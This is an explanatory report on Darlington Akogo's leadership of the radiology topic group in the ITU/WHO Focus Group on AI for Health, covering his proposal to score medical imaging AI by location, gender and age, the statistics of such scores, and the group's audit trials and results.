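# Darlington Akogo's role in the WHO–ITU Focus Group on AI for Health

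## The Focus Group and how Akogo came to lead its radiology work

Darlington Akogo is the founder and chief executive of minoHealth AI Labs, a Ghanaian company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) for health care. He also founded karaAgro AI, which works on detecting plant pests and diseases, and a training institute for AI and data science, according to ITU's short biography *Darlington AKOGO*. From January 2020 he led the radiology work of the ITU/WHO Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health, an international body that aimed to develop a standard way of testing medical AI. Radiology uses images such as X-rays, mammograms and CT scans to diagnose disease.

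### Why ITU and WHO created the Focus Group

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications, and much of its work consists of writing technical standards. The World Health Organization (WHO) is the UN's health agency. The plan for a joint project dates from ITU's AI for Good conference in Geneva in May 2018. ITU's *Onboarding document*, a guide for newcomers, argues that health AI systems need thorough validation because any technical flaw can affect people's lives, and that international standards for that validation require specialists in both health care and information technology. Study Group 16, a committee in ITU's standardization arm, established the Focus Group in July 2018. Its members first met at WHO headquarters that September.

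In the Focus Group's founding paper, Salathé, Wiegand and Wenzel (2018) promised a standardized assessment framework with open benchmarks for AI that helps with diagnosis, triage or treatment decisions. A benchmark is a fixed test run on different systems under the same conditions so that people can compare the scores. The group decided to produce written guidelines that any country could use and a software platform for testing AI systems independently.

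Anyone could join the Focus Group for free with an ordinary ITU user account. Members worked in two kinds of sub-group. Working groups covered issues common to all medical AI, such as ethics, regulation, data handling and clinical evaluation. Topic groups each took one health area, such as snakebite or psychiatry, and worked out how to test AI in it. Competing companies could join the same topic group. The leader of a topic group was called the topic driver.

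Most of the work was writing and rewriting documents. A member would submit a paper, present it at the next general meeting (held roughly every three months) and answer questions. The meeting could then adopt the paper as an official output. A topic group's main output was its topic description document, which was supposed to cover every aspect of benchmarking in that area. Drivers brought revised versions to successive meetings, and the group worked the agreed changes into the text.

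The Focus Group ended with seven working groups, 24 topic groups and 36 finished documents, according to its final report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*. ITU's *AI4H use cases* (2023) lists 15 topic groups with an approved topic description document, including radiology, and nine that ITU archived without one.

### The intended benchmarking procedure

The plan was the same for every topic group. Akogo set it out in January 2020 when he invited people to join his, in ITU's *Call for Topic Group Participation* (2020):

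1. The topic group agrees on a task, which could be something like spotting pneumonia on a chest X-ray. The task has to address a health problem that affects many people or is hard to treat, and AI has to offer a tangible improvement on current practice. The group also fixes the format of the inputs and outputs, and the metrics by which it will score them.
2. The group collects undisclosed test data, meaning labelled cases that developers have not seen. These have to come from a variety of people, hospitals and machines, because a system that works in one setting may fail in another.
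3. The Focus Group runs the AI on its own computers. The system receives one case at a time and makes a prediction, which the evaluators compare with the "ground truth", the label they accept as correct.
4. The developers receive their results, and the scores go on a leaderboard, possibly without names.

Secrecy matters because a developer who has the test cases can tune a system to do well on them, and the score is then a poor guide to how it would do on new patients. Running the AI centrally keeps the images secret because they never leave the evaluators' machines. *Radiology*, a paper Akogo had written for the group the year before (Akogo, 2020), described a looser arrangement in which developers would download the images and send back only their system's answers.

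Work of this kind often reports sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a system correctly flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. Suppose a system gives nine X-rays a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of disease. The four ill patients score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five healthy patients score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the system flags everything above 0.5, it catches three of the four ill patients (75% sensitivity) and clears four of the five healthy ones (80% specificity). If the cut-off is 0.25, it catches all four ill patients (100% sensitivity) but clears only three of the healthy ones (60% specificity).

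The third metric, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), does not depend on the choice of cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged) at every possible cut-off. The AUC is also the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. In the example, the diseased case scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect system 1.0. A hospital still has to choose a cut-off before it can use the system, and it cannot work out from the AUC alone how many patients the system will miss at that cut-off.

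In his paper, Akogo mistakenly put the word "specificity" next to the false positive rate. The two add up to 100%, so at the 0.5 cut-off in the example, where the false positive rate is 20%, specificity is 80%.

### From New Delhi to Brasilia

minoHealth filed Akogo's paper on 21 October 2019 as a proposal for a new topic group, as the document list in ITU's *FG-AI4H Documents* (2019) shows. The idea was a single platform for testing AI on any kind of radiological image, with separate scores by place, gender and age. It was on the agenda for the Focus Group's seventh meeting, in New Delhi on 13–15 November 2019. But the author was not available to present it, and the participants put off the discussion, according to ITU's *Report of the 7th meeting (Meeting G) of the Focus Group* (2019).

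The Focus Group already had a topic group in a neighbouring field, radiotherapy (the treatment of disease with radiation). It dated from the Shanghai meeting of April 2019 and had produced no documents. Its driver, Zhenzhou (Joe) Wu of the Chinese company Biomind, did not attend the New Delhi meeting.

At the next meeting, in Brasilia on 22–24 January 2020, minoHealth resubmitted its paper unchanged under a new number. Wu was absent again, and his group still had nothing on file. According to the minutes in ITU's *Report of the 8th meeting (Meeting H) of the Focus Group* (2020), participants re-scoped the radiotherapy group along the lines of Akogo's proposal rather than opening another. They renamed it "AI for radiology" and made him its driver. The minutes describe the old group as an inactive one "on radiology", although it had covered radiotherapy, which is a quite different specialty.

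The appointment is good evidence of Akogo's initiative, but weak evidence that ITU or WHO had compared him with other experts and preferred him. The minutes mention no rival candidate, and the job tended to go to whoever proposed a topic and was willing to work on it. Andrés Valdivieso, who proposed a topic group on diabetes at the same meeting, became its driver, and the people who proposed the groups on dentistry and falsified medicine had become their drivers in New Delhi.

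The post covered only part of medical imaging. Chest CT had its own topic group under Kuan Chen of Infervision, another Chinese company. Dentistry and tuberculosis, which both involve X-rays, also had their own groups.

### The radiology group and its document

Akogo's first call for participants listed only four members of the new group: himself, Xavier Lewis-Palmer and Vincent Appiah, all of minoHealth, and Benjamin Dabo Sarkodie, head of radiology at the Euracare Diagnostic Center. Euracare also had ties to minoHealth, as Akogo's paper had named it among the Ghanaian institutions with which minoHealth was already working to collect images.

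The topic group did broaden. Its final product, ITU's *Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on AI for radiology (TG-Radiology)* (DEL10.12, 2023), lists Akogo as editor and 15 other people as contributors, three of them from minoHealth. The others include three researchers at the Universidade de Brasília, Judy Wawira Gichoya of Emory University in the United States, Andrew Murchison of Oxford University Hospitals, Camilo Sotomayor of the Clinical Hospital of the University of Chile, a contributor from a Peruvian university, and three people from American technology companies.

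According to the document's progress notes, for the May 2021 meeting Appiah reviewed earlier work on benchmarking, Akogo summarized a British project on testing COVID-19 models, and the Brasília researchers reported experiments on image compression. For September 2021, Issah Abubakari Samori of minoHealth wrote an overview of ethics, Gichoya added a study of AI that recognizes a patient's race from medical images, and Akogo extended the list of metrics by ten. He later contributed a section on a clinical study in Africa. The outside members mostly contributed self-contained pieces from their own research. The plan for the testing platform came from Akogo's 2019 paper, and long passages of that paper reappear in DEL10.12, lightly edited.

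The Focus Group approved the document on 15 September 2023 through an online procedure, about two weeks before the group closed on 30 September. ITU then published it, with September 2023 on the cover and 2025 in the copyright line. The document does not seem to have been checked very closely. The summary on the opening pages describes it as specifying a benchmark for "AI-based symptom assessment", which was the subject of a different topic group. The phrase is probably left over from a shared template.

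ITU's cover note classes DEL10.12 as "informative". In standards work, an informative text, unlike a "normative" one, explains or suggests without setting requirements. ITU adds that mandatory provisions are outside the document's scope, and that ITU Recommendations should refer to it only bibliographically. A later standard may therefore list it as background reading, but should not turn its contents into requirements by citing it.

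An ITU Recommendation is a formal standard. It can contain requirements that a product must meet for its maker to claim conformity, but it is voluntary unless a government writes it into law. A regulation is law from the start, and a regulator can use it to keep a medical device off the market. DEL10.12 is neither a Recommendation nor a regulation, so a company could ignore it and still sell its software. This is not a criticism of the radiology group in particular, because ITU put the same note on its general introduction to the topic groups' documents.

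### After the Focus Group

Before the Focus Group ended, ITU, WHO and the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) launched its successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health (GI-AI4H). The launch took place on 5 July 2023, according to the old group's home page, ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*.

Akogo was part of the handover. The agenda for the Initiative's first meeting, in Riyadh, lists him as a speaker on AI in radiology on 1 November 2023 (GI-AI4H, 2023). GI-AI4H's *Preliminary Report of the 1st Workshop and Meeting* names him as interim chair of a radiology topic group. That appointment, like the others made in Riyadh, still needed confirmation from the Initiative's steering committee. On 6 December 2023 the transition team put all these arrangements on hold until the three agencies had completed a formal agreement.

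The steering committee did not meet until September 2024. For the second general meeting, in Singapore in March 2025, the organizers planned to bring over only "selected and refined" topic groups from the old structure, according to GI-AI4H's *Global Initiative on AI for Health Meeting*. Six topic groups presented their progress there, but radiology was not among them (GI-AI4H, 2025). Its absence does not necessarily mean the group had dissolved, since the tuberculosis and ophthalmology groups, which had also finished their documents, did not present either.

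By then the emphasis had also shifted away from a central platform with a leaderboard. The new working group on evaluation planned toolkits that governments could adapt to their own circumstances, and its members agreed that they were not in a position to certify or evaluate particular products. In July 2026 the three agencies presented joint guidelines on intellectual property, data governance and regulation for developers of health AI, which Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines* described as non-binding. The Initiative scheduled its third meeting for Hangzhou, China, on 16–18 September 2026, and GI-AI4H's *Global call for AI for health case studies* asked for examples of AI already in use in health care.

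It is unclear whether Akogo still chairs a radiology group in the Initiative. Africa HBS Club's *Darlington Akogo*, a speaker page for a February 2025 conference, lists him as the current chair of one under WHO, ITU and the Initiative. A later speaker biography from DSI-Africa repeats the claim in the same words. Speakers often supply such texts themselves, so the two pages probably aren't independent evidence. ITU's biography links the post to the Focus Group, which no longer exists. WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health*, the agency's main page on the Initiative, names no topic group chairs. The best official support for the claim is still the interim appointment in Riyadh, which was awaiting the steering committee's approval when the transition team suspended the process.

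## The proposal: score medical AI by place, gender and age

Akogo's 2019 paper starts from a shortage of radiologists. He put the number at 34 in all of Ghana and about two in Liberia, and argued that AI could take on some of the work. But there was no standard way to check whether a system would work on patients unlike those it was trained on. He proposed scoring each system separately by location, gender and age, in a grid, and called this "precision evaluation". An average score alone would not reveal that a system did well on men and badly on women, or well in California and badly in Accra.

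The same proposal appears in an October 2020 draft of the topic group's document, ITU's *TDD update (TG-Radiology)* (2020). The final version, ITU's DEL10.12, keeps the proposal and corrects the slip about specificity.

### The evidence that performance drops at new hospitals

Akogo relied mainly on two studies. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on X-rays from those two sites and from Indiana. Akogo reported AUCs of 0.93–0.94 at the training sites and 0.75–0.89 elsewhere. These ranges are the 95% confidence intervals of a single model, which scored 0.931 on new images from the two training sites and 0.815 in Indiana. The Indiana interval is wide because only 39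 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

The comparison also exaggerates the drop. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861. A network could tell the two hospitals apart in more than 99.9% of cases, partly from the metal markers technicians place in the corner of the image. When Zech and colleagues scored the same model within one hospital at a time, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, neither better than its AUC in Indiana.

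The models trained at a single hospital are better evidence for Akogo's argument. The NIH model's score fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai model's fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but with 39 cases there, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate drop.

Akogo's other main source was a review of AI for medical images by Liu and colleagues (2019), *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases*. He wrote that they had analysed 31,587 studies, but this was the number of search results, and they included 82. Of these, 69 contained enough data to calculate accuracy, 25 tested the AI on outside data, and 14 of those 25 compared it with health professionals on the same images. In these 14, AI and professionals did about equally well (sensitivity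 was 87.0% for AI and 86.4% for professionals, and specificity was 92.5% for AI and 90.5% for professionals). This was some evidence that AI could match professionals, but most of the included studies did not make this comparison.

Recent work confirms that performance can drop at a new hospital, but the size of the drop varies widely. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven network designs on each of four public collections of chest X-rays and tested them on all four. One network scored 0.921 on the NIH collection it was trained on and 0.516 on images from Stanford Hospital, barely better than guessing. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a similar network on the same NIH collection. Its average AUC fell only from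 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, and on a different set of conditions it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi.

Labels may explain part of the difference. Chapagai and colleagues tested on labels that several radiologists had agreed on, whereas Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had mostly extracted from written reports. Two radiologists who checked a sample of those extracted labels disagreed with many of them. The two teams also chose their images differently, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the labels.

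Similar caution applies to a 2026 competition in which every entry did better on outside images than on the internal test set. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), the organizers' paper, warns against concluding that outside tests are easier, since the outside set held just 79 images with a different mix of conditions. A location score therefore reflects the hospital's labels and case mix as well as the AI. It can still be useful. In *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a study of chest X-rays in Thailand, adapting a model to local patients closed much of the gap. Rafferty and Rajan also found weaker results for under-represented age and sex groups, which supports including age and gender in Akogo's grid.

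### How the platform would work

Akogo called the platform "radiograph-agnostic" because it was meant for any kind of radiological image. It would cover only classification, so a system that outlines a tumour or measures a bone would need a different test. For a developer, the steps would be:

1. Register. The local WHO or ITU office might assess the organization in person to confirm that it is genuine, and a moderate fee would help to maintain the platform.
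2. Download the test images and a CSV file (a simple spreadsheet) with two columns, one holding an ID for each image and the other left blank for the AI's answers.
3. Run the AI on its own computers, fill in the blank column and upload the file. Akogo planned to provide scripts to help with this.
4. Receive the results. The platform would compare the answers with the true labels and report the ROC curve, the AUC and the accuracy (the share of answers that are right), alongside the performance of radiologists.

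Each system would get four location scores, for its country, region (such as West Africa), continent and the world. Each score would include an AUC for each gender and each age group. "Country" means the country where the developers built the system, because Akogo wanted to help them judge how far they could expand. This is less helpful to buyers, because a Ghanaian hospital considering an American system would see how it performed in the United States and worldwide, but not in Ghana. The platform could easily add a score for Ghana if it had enough Ghanaian images.

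Hospitals would supply the images, along with each patient's age and gender and the hospital's location. For each condition, a panel of expert radiologists would check the quality and make sure the set included difficult cases and a variety of patients. Akogo hoped that public credit would persuade hospitals and radiologists to take part. He did not explain how the panel would settle disagreements about the correct label.

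The main privacy risk he discussed was a linkage attack, in which someone matches a patient's date of birth, gender and location against a public record such as a voter list. Developers would therefore get the images without any demographic data. The platform would store age in years instead of date of birth, and could reduce location to the country. The expert panel would still see these details. Akogo also suggested exploring differential privacy, which adds random noise to data so that it reveals little about any individual.

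One weakness is the choice of metrics. When Chapagai and colleagues tested their network on Stanford X-rays, its sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at the cut-off they had tuned on NIH data. The AUC stayed above 0.82 because the network still ranked patients fairly well, even though almost none of those with edema reached the cut-off. The problem might not have shown up in the accuracy either, since only 121 of the 720 Stanford X-rays showed edema and a system that never flagged it would be right 83% of the time. DEL10.12 lists sensitivity and specificity in its general catalogue of metrics, but the platform would need to report both at the cut-off a hospital would use.

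### Comparison with radiologists, and autonomy

Besides the expert panel, Akogo wanted "test radiologists" from around the world to classify the same images without seeing the labels. Ideally they would read images from their own region, so that the platform could compare, for example, an AI's score on West African images with that of West African radiologists. He argued that this comparison would help decide how much autonomy to give a system. The idea seems to be that an AI needs less supervision if it at least matches the radiologists who would otherwise read the images.

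This is a reasonable starting point, but Akogo did not define levels of autonomy or say what score would justify each. Because the standard is relative, the same system making the same errors could qualify for more autonomy in a region where radiologists perform worse. Two readers with equal AUCs may also make different mistakes, some much more dangerous than others. A checklist elsewhere in DEL10.12 links a product's autonomy to the risk and the seriousness of its clinical use, neither of which the grid measures.

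Comparing AUCs can also be unfair, because an AI scores each image on a fine scale, while a radiologist who is asked to classify it may only answer yes or no. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, pointed out that the usual calculation tends to underestimate the AUC when readers have only a few categories to choose from. In the earlier example of nine X-rays, the full scores gave an AUC of 0.85. Someone who gave the patients the same scores but reported only whether each score was above 0.5 would have 75% sensitivity, 80% specificity and an AUC of 0.775. A fair test would ask radiologists to rate their suspicion on a scale, or would compare sensitivity at the same specificity.

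### How much data the grid needs

Akogo did not fix the number of age groups. With five, the grid would have 42 distinct scores for each condition: 4 by location, 8 by location and gender, 20 by location and age, and 10 by gender and age. These include the overall scores for men, women and each age group, because "world" is one of the locations. Every score requires enough patients with the disease and enough without it.

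Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a rough idea of how many. If A is the AUC, d the number of diseased cases and h the number of healthy ones, the standard error is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (h − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (d × h)}

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ approximates the chance that two random diseased cases both score above one healthy case, and Q₂ the chance that one diseased case scores above two healthy ones. They enter the formula because the pairs behind an AUC overlap: a single unusual patient affects many of them.

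For an AUC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. With 10 cases of each kind, the formula gives √[(0.090 + 0.074 + 0.384)/100], or 0.074. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.145.

| Diseased cases | Healthy cases | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.074 | ±0.145 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.046 | ±0.090 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.032 | ±0.063 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.023 | ±0.044 |

With 10 diseased and 10 healthy cases in a group, a measured AUC of 0.90 is compatible with a true value of about 0.76, so the score is weak evidence of whether the system is good or mediocre for that group. Comparing two groups is harder because both scores are uncertain. For two separate groups with 100 diseased and 100 healthy cases each, the margin of error on the difference is about ±0.06, which is small enough to detect a large gap but not a small one.

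Getting 100 of each in all five age groups would take 1,000 images per condition for a single country, and the platform would need another 1,000 for every other country where a developer is based. This is difficult for rare conditions. The Hanoi collection that Chapagai and colleagues used has 3,000 X-rays but only 18 cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), an average of fewer than four per age group. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on fairness in small subgroups, tested how often its method detected a gap of fixed size planted in the data. The method detected the gap in about 9% of runs with 5 cases in the subgroup and in about 95% with 120.

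The number of scores is also a problem. Even if every interval is calculated correctly, about two of the 42 will miss the true value by chance, and a developer or a critic could pick those out. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit that addresses this with a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. Each group then needs even more patients.

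Akogo anticipated the shortage of data and suggested that the platform could merge categories, for instance by dropping the country score and reporting only region or continent and world. If a country had too few test radiologists, the platform would use the regional, continental or global average. He did not give a minimum number of cases or mention confidence intervals. *meval* (2025), which presents a statistical toolbox for subgroup analysis, includes both.

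Merging small groups is sensible, and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends it as one option, along with collecting more data. But countries with few images would lose their own scores first, and these are likely to include many that Akogo most wanted to serve. Merging can also inflate the result, as it did for Zech and colleagues, whose model scored 0.931 on two hospitals combined but no more than 0.805 on either alone. A system could similarly get a higher "world" score by recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from. Calculating the AUC within each hospital and then averaging would avoid this.

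Akogo planned to launch the platform with 12 chest conditions from three public collections, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH set, which together hold almost 700,000 images. All three come from the United States. Until other hospitals contributed images, an American system would have had identical country, region, continent and world scores, and a Ghanaian system would have had no score for Ghana. Akogo offered some of the images that minoHealth was collecting in Ghana.

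### Letting developers download the test

A developer who has the test images can pay a radiologist to label them and submit the radiologist's answers as the AI's. The images can also end up in the training data, by accident or on purpose. Keeping the labels secret doesn't prevent either. The risk of test images ending up in training data was greater for the three public collections, because researchers already used them widely for training.

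Akogo's reason for the download was to protect intellectual property, since developers would hand over only their system's answers and not the system itself. A few months later he issued ITU's call for participants, which described the AI running on the Focus Group's computers instead. DEL10.12 still retains the download procedure from 2019.

The same document describes a British scheme that protects both the test images and the developer's software. The National Health Service (NHS) built a database of more than 40,000 chest images, mostly X-rays, from people with and without COVID-19. Independent assessors review each developer's application and write a test plan for the system. The system then runs on unseen images in a cloud service that the NHS provides. The developer never gets access to the images, and confidentiality contracts cover the software. After the test, the developer receives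 a written report, including sensitivity and specificity, and can use it to support an application to the UK's medical device regulator.

Akogo wrote this description himself, so he knew of a workable alternative by 2021. The British scheme was free for developers, but each assessment took 12–16 weeks and someone had to pay for the assessors and the computing. Downloads are much cheaper, which matters for a volunteer group with no testing centre. They could be good enough for research, where a developer gains little by cheating, but they are a poor basis for deciding how much autonomy to give a system.

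### Race

The grid has no category for race, although another part of DEL10.12 calls for one. There, Judy Wawira Gichoya describes a study in which she and her colleagues trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, which human experts cannot do. For chest X-rays, the models' average AUC was 0.974 on data from the same source as the training data and 0.949 on outside data.

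The researchers found no simple explanation. The AUC for predicting race was only 0.55 from body mass index alone and 0.561 from disease labels. The models still scored 0.937 on X-rays with no abnormal findings. They could also predict race from many different parts of the image, so cropping or masking it would not reliably remove the information.

A diagnostic system that can recognize race does not necessarily use it or make more mistakes for some groups. Another experiment provides somewhat closer evidence. The researchers could predict race, with an AUC of 0.85, from the internal output of networks trained for other tasks, such as detecting disease. The worry is that a system could treat racial groups differently without any radiologist noticing, since radiologists cannot see race in an X-ray and often do not have it on file. Gichoya's section therefore calls for audits by race, sex and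 age, and for image collections to record self-reported race where possible.

Akogo's grid covers sex and age but would not show a racial gap within a country. His 2019 paper came before Gichoya's contribution, but he edited the final document and could have added race as a category. Adding it would have made the shortage of data worse, because three racial groups, combined with location, gender and age in the same way, would raise the number of scores from 42 to 75. The racial categories would also have to differ between countries. Gichoya and her colleagues sorted American patients into black, white and Asian, which would be of little use for comparing groups of patients within Ghana.

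## What the tests found

DEL10.12, the radiology group's final document, contains no results from the platform Akogo designed. Its pictures of a prototype show the same accuracy figures for Ghana, West Africa, Africa and the world, 80% for AI and 75% for radiologists, so they are evidently placeholders. The document does cover a trial audit of COVID-19 software, a study in which minoHealth compared its own models with Ghanaian radiologists, and some experiments on image compression.

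### The COVID-19 audit trial

The audit trial was part of a wider project in which the Focus Group tried out its assessment method on real models. Under the plan in ITU's *DEL7.3 Update* (2022), each topic group would have a team of about eight auditors with expertise in AI, medicine, regulation and ethics. The team would adapt a shared checklist, write a script to calculate the scores and run the model on an online platform. It would then report the results and a score for how well the product met the requirements.

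For radiology, the task was to diagnose COVID-19 from a chest X-ray. In his February 2022 slide presentation, *Topic Group on AI for Radiology*, Akogo (2022) listed 14 team members and two open-source models, COVID-Net and COVID-Next. Team member Vasantha Kumar Venugopal supplied 917 undisclosed cases from Mahajan Imaging in India. Of these patients, 436 had tested positive on RT-PCR, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material, and 481 had tested negative.

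This was a good test set in some respects. A laboratory test does not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray, although some infected people have normal-looking lungs and even an excellent reader would miss them. The set was also large enough to give a precise overall score. A measured AUC of 0.90 would have a margin of error of about ±0.02 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. But all the images came from one provider in one country, so they could yield a score for only one location. Neither the slides nor DEL10.12 gives the patients' ages or gender.

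Akogo set up a page for the test on the Focus Group's platform, health.aiaudit.org, with five metrics: AUC, accuracy, recall (also called sensitivity), precision (the share of flagged cases that have the disease) and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Specificity was not included, but anyone with the accuracy and recall could calculate it, because the numbers of positive and negative cases are public. For example, an accuracy of 85% and a recall of 80% would imply a specificity of about 90%.

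None of the ITU documents on the trial gives a score for either model on the 917 cases. A picture in DEL10.12 captioned "Model results after trial audits" shows a mostly empty form. It lists COVID-Next as the model and accuracy and F1 as the metrics, but gives no values for them. The fields for sample size, risks, limitations and recommendations are blank.

It is also unclear whether or when the team finished the test. Four topic groups had completed their audit reports by the Berlin meeting of 31 May to 2 June 2022, according to ITU's *Report of the 15th meeting (Meeting O) of the Focus Group* (2022). The minutes do not name the four groups, but they describe the radiology group as still working on its test. The form is dated 09/06/2022, probably 9 June, a week after the meeting. ITU's March 2023 minutes still listed the test among the group's current work. People could read audit reports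 on the platform, according to the Berlin minutes, so scores may have appeared there even though the final document omits them.

It is also unclear why the form gives two public image collections as its data source instead of Mahajan Imaging. The model's user instructions, *COVID Next Pytorch*, describe building its dataset from the same two collections, so whoever filled in the form probably described the model's dataset rather than the audit's. The team may instead have run COVID-Next on the public images. In that case a score would be worth little, because the model could have been trained on the same images.

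The developers warned in *COVID Next Pytorch* that the model was not ready for real use because they had too few COVID-19 images and not enough variety, but it was still suitable for a rehearsal. The trial shows that volunteers could obtain undisclosed data, agree on metrics and set up a test page. Without scores, it provides no evidence of either model's accuracy.

### The checklist

The checklist in DEL10.12 has 48 items, which run from planning a product to maintaining it after release. Most have a level of importance, usually "mandatory" or "preferred". These five are all mandatory:

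- **Patient overlap.** Has the developer made sure that no patient appears in both the training and the test data?
- **Label quality.** If people labelled the images, how did the developer check that the labels were right?
- **Cut-off.** What score counts as a positive result, and what is the clinical reason for choosing it?
- **Variation between patients.** Has the developer estimated the risk that performance changes with age, sex, race, other illnesses or the severity of the disease? This comes closest to Akogo's grid, and unlike the grid it includes race.
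- **Patient outcomes.** Has anyone compared patients whose doctors used the system with patients whose doctors did not?

The effort these items require varies widely. A developer could report a cut-off in one sentence, but comparing patient outcomes might take years. Few early-stage products could meet every mandatory item.

The radiology team completed the checklist. Akogo summed up the team's verdict as "Very detailed" and "Too long, can be reduced", and added that some items could be combined. The version in DEL10.12 is still labelled "Working draft" and includes a request for experts to suggest changes. Its last column, for the proof behind each answer, is blank throughout, so readers cannot see how COVID-Next did on any item.

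The checklist also has no pass marks. For instance, it includes an item for a system's cut-off but sets no minimum sensitivity. The project plan left each audit team to decide how to calculate its compliance scores, which would make it hard to compare products audited by different teams.

### minoHealth's test of its own models

*MINOHEALTH.AI* (Akogo, Sarkodie and colleagues, 2022) came closer to what Akogo had proposed, because it compared AI with radiologists and broke down the results by country and sex. It tested two of minoHealth's proprietary models on cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pleural effusion (excess fluid between the membranes around the lungs).

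The researchers picked 100 chest X-rays at random: 59 from Euracare in Accra, 20 from the VinBig collection in Vietnam and 21 from CheXpert, Stanford's collection in the United States. They shuffled and renamed the images, then gave them to four radiologists from Euracare and Korle Bu Teaching Hospital, who had 5–20 years of experience and worked independently. The researchers also averaged the four radiologists' answers for each image, as a rough stand-in for a team reading the X-rays together.

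| Condition | AUC of the two models | AUC of individual radiologists | AUC of the four combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.89 and 0.97 | 0.77–0.87 | 0.94 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.96 and 0.91 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.89 |

Both models outperformed each of the four radiologists on both conditions. The AI's lead over the four radiologists combined was smaller, and one model did worse than the combined group on cardiomegaly. A different model apparently performed best on each condition, so a hospital would need both models to get the best results.

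The models did worse on the Vietnamese images. One scored 0.76 for cardiomegaly and the other 0.83 for pleural effusion, while both scored above 0.9 on images from Ghana and the United States. The radiologists did no better than the models on the Vietnamese images, which suggests that those images may have been harder.

It is difficult to tell from 20 images, however. If half of them showed cardiomegaly, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a margin of about ±0.22 around 0.76, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.98, almost perfect. An uneven split would widen the margin. The good American result is also uncertain because it comes from only 21 images.

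The breakdown by sex has a similar problem, because it covers only 36 women and 64 men. For cardiomegaly, the models scored 0.94 and 1.0 on women and 0.86 and 0.93 on men. For pleural effusion, they scored 0.97 and 1.0 on women and 0.91 and 0.93 on men. The researchers suggested that anatomical differences, such as breast tissue, might explain the gap. But the difference between 0.94 and 0.86 could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about ±0.12 even with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients. The models scored higher on women in all four comparisons, but these involve the same 100 patients and are not independent. The study did not report results by age, the remaining part of Akogo's grid.

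More worryingly, the model that scored 0.76 in Vietnam also had very poor sensitivity for cardiomegaly across the whole test, far below the other model and the radiologists. Its overall AUC was still respectable, so its cut-off was probably too high.

DEL10.12's summary of the study omits the Vietnamese scores, the poor sensitivity and the AUCs of the four radiologists combined, but still concludes that the systems can match several radiologists working together.

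### How fair the comparison was

Akogo and colleagues leave some of the checklist's mandatory questions unanswered, including who decided the true labels for the 59 Euracare images and how. If one Euracare radiologist labelled them from the X-rays alone, some of the test radiologists' "mistakes" would be reasonable disagreements with a colleague. If the same person also labelled the training images, the models would have an unfair advantage because they would have learned that person's labelling habits.

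The paper does not describe the training data either. minoHealth was already working with Euracare to collect images in 2019, and developers can train on the Vietnamese and American collections. If the models were trained on other images from these three sources, the test measured their performance in familiar settings, not at a new hospital. It is also unclear whether any patients appeared in both the training and test data.

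The test was probably easier than hospital work, too. Every X-ray was either normal or showed cardiomegaly, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) or both. Hospital patients may also have pneumonia, tuberculosis or tumours, and a system may mistake one of these for an effusion. Akogo's own proposal called for difficult cases in every test set.

The way the radiologists answered may have lowered their scores. They recorded their diagnoses in a spreadsheet, and the paper does not mention a rating scale. If they answered only yes or no, each radiologist has a single point on the ROC graph, which straight lines join to the two corners. The area under those lines is

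AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

A radiologist with 70% sensitivity and 96% specificity would get 0.83, probably less than the same person would have scored on a finer scale.

The combined result fits this explanation. Averaging four yes-or-no answers gives a five-step scale, from zero yes votes to four. On cardiomegaly, the combined AUC was 0.94, although no radiologist scored above 0.87 alone. Part of that rise may come from the finer scale and part from the radiologists correcting one another's mistakes, but the study cannot separate the two effects.

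The researchers also compared sensitivity and specificity directly, which avoids the problem. For pleural effusion, at least one model beat the radiologists on each measure, though not necessarily the same model on both. This is better evidence for the AI than the AUCs are.

The study also departed from Akogo's plan for regional comparisons. Doctors working in Ghana read the Vietnamese and American images as well, so the results for those countries do not show how the models compare with radiologists there.

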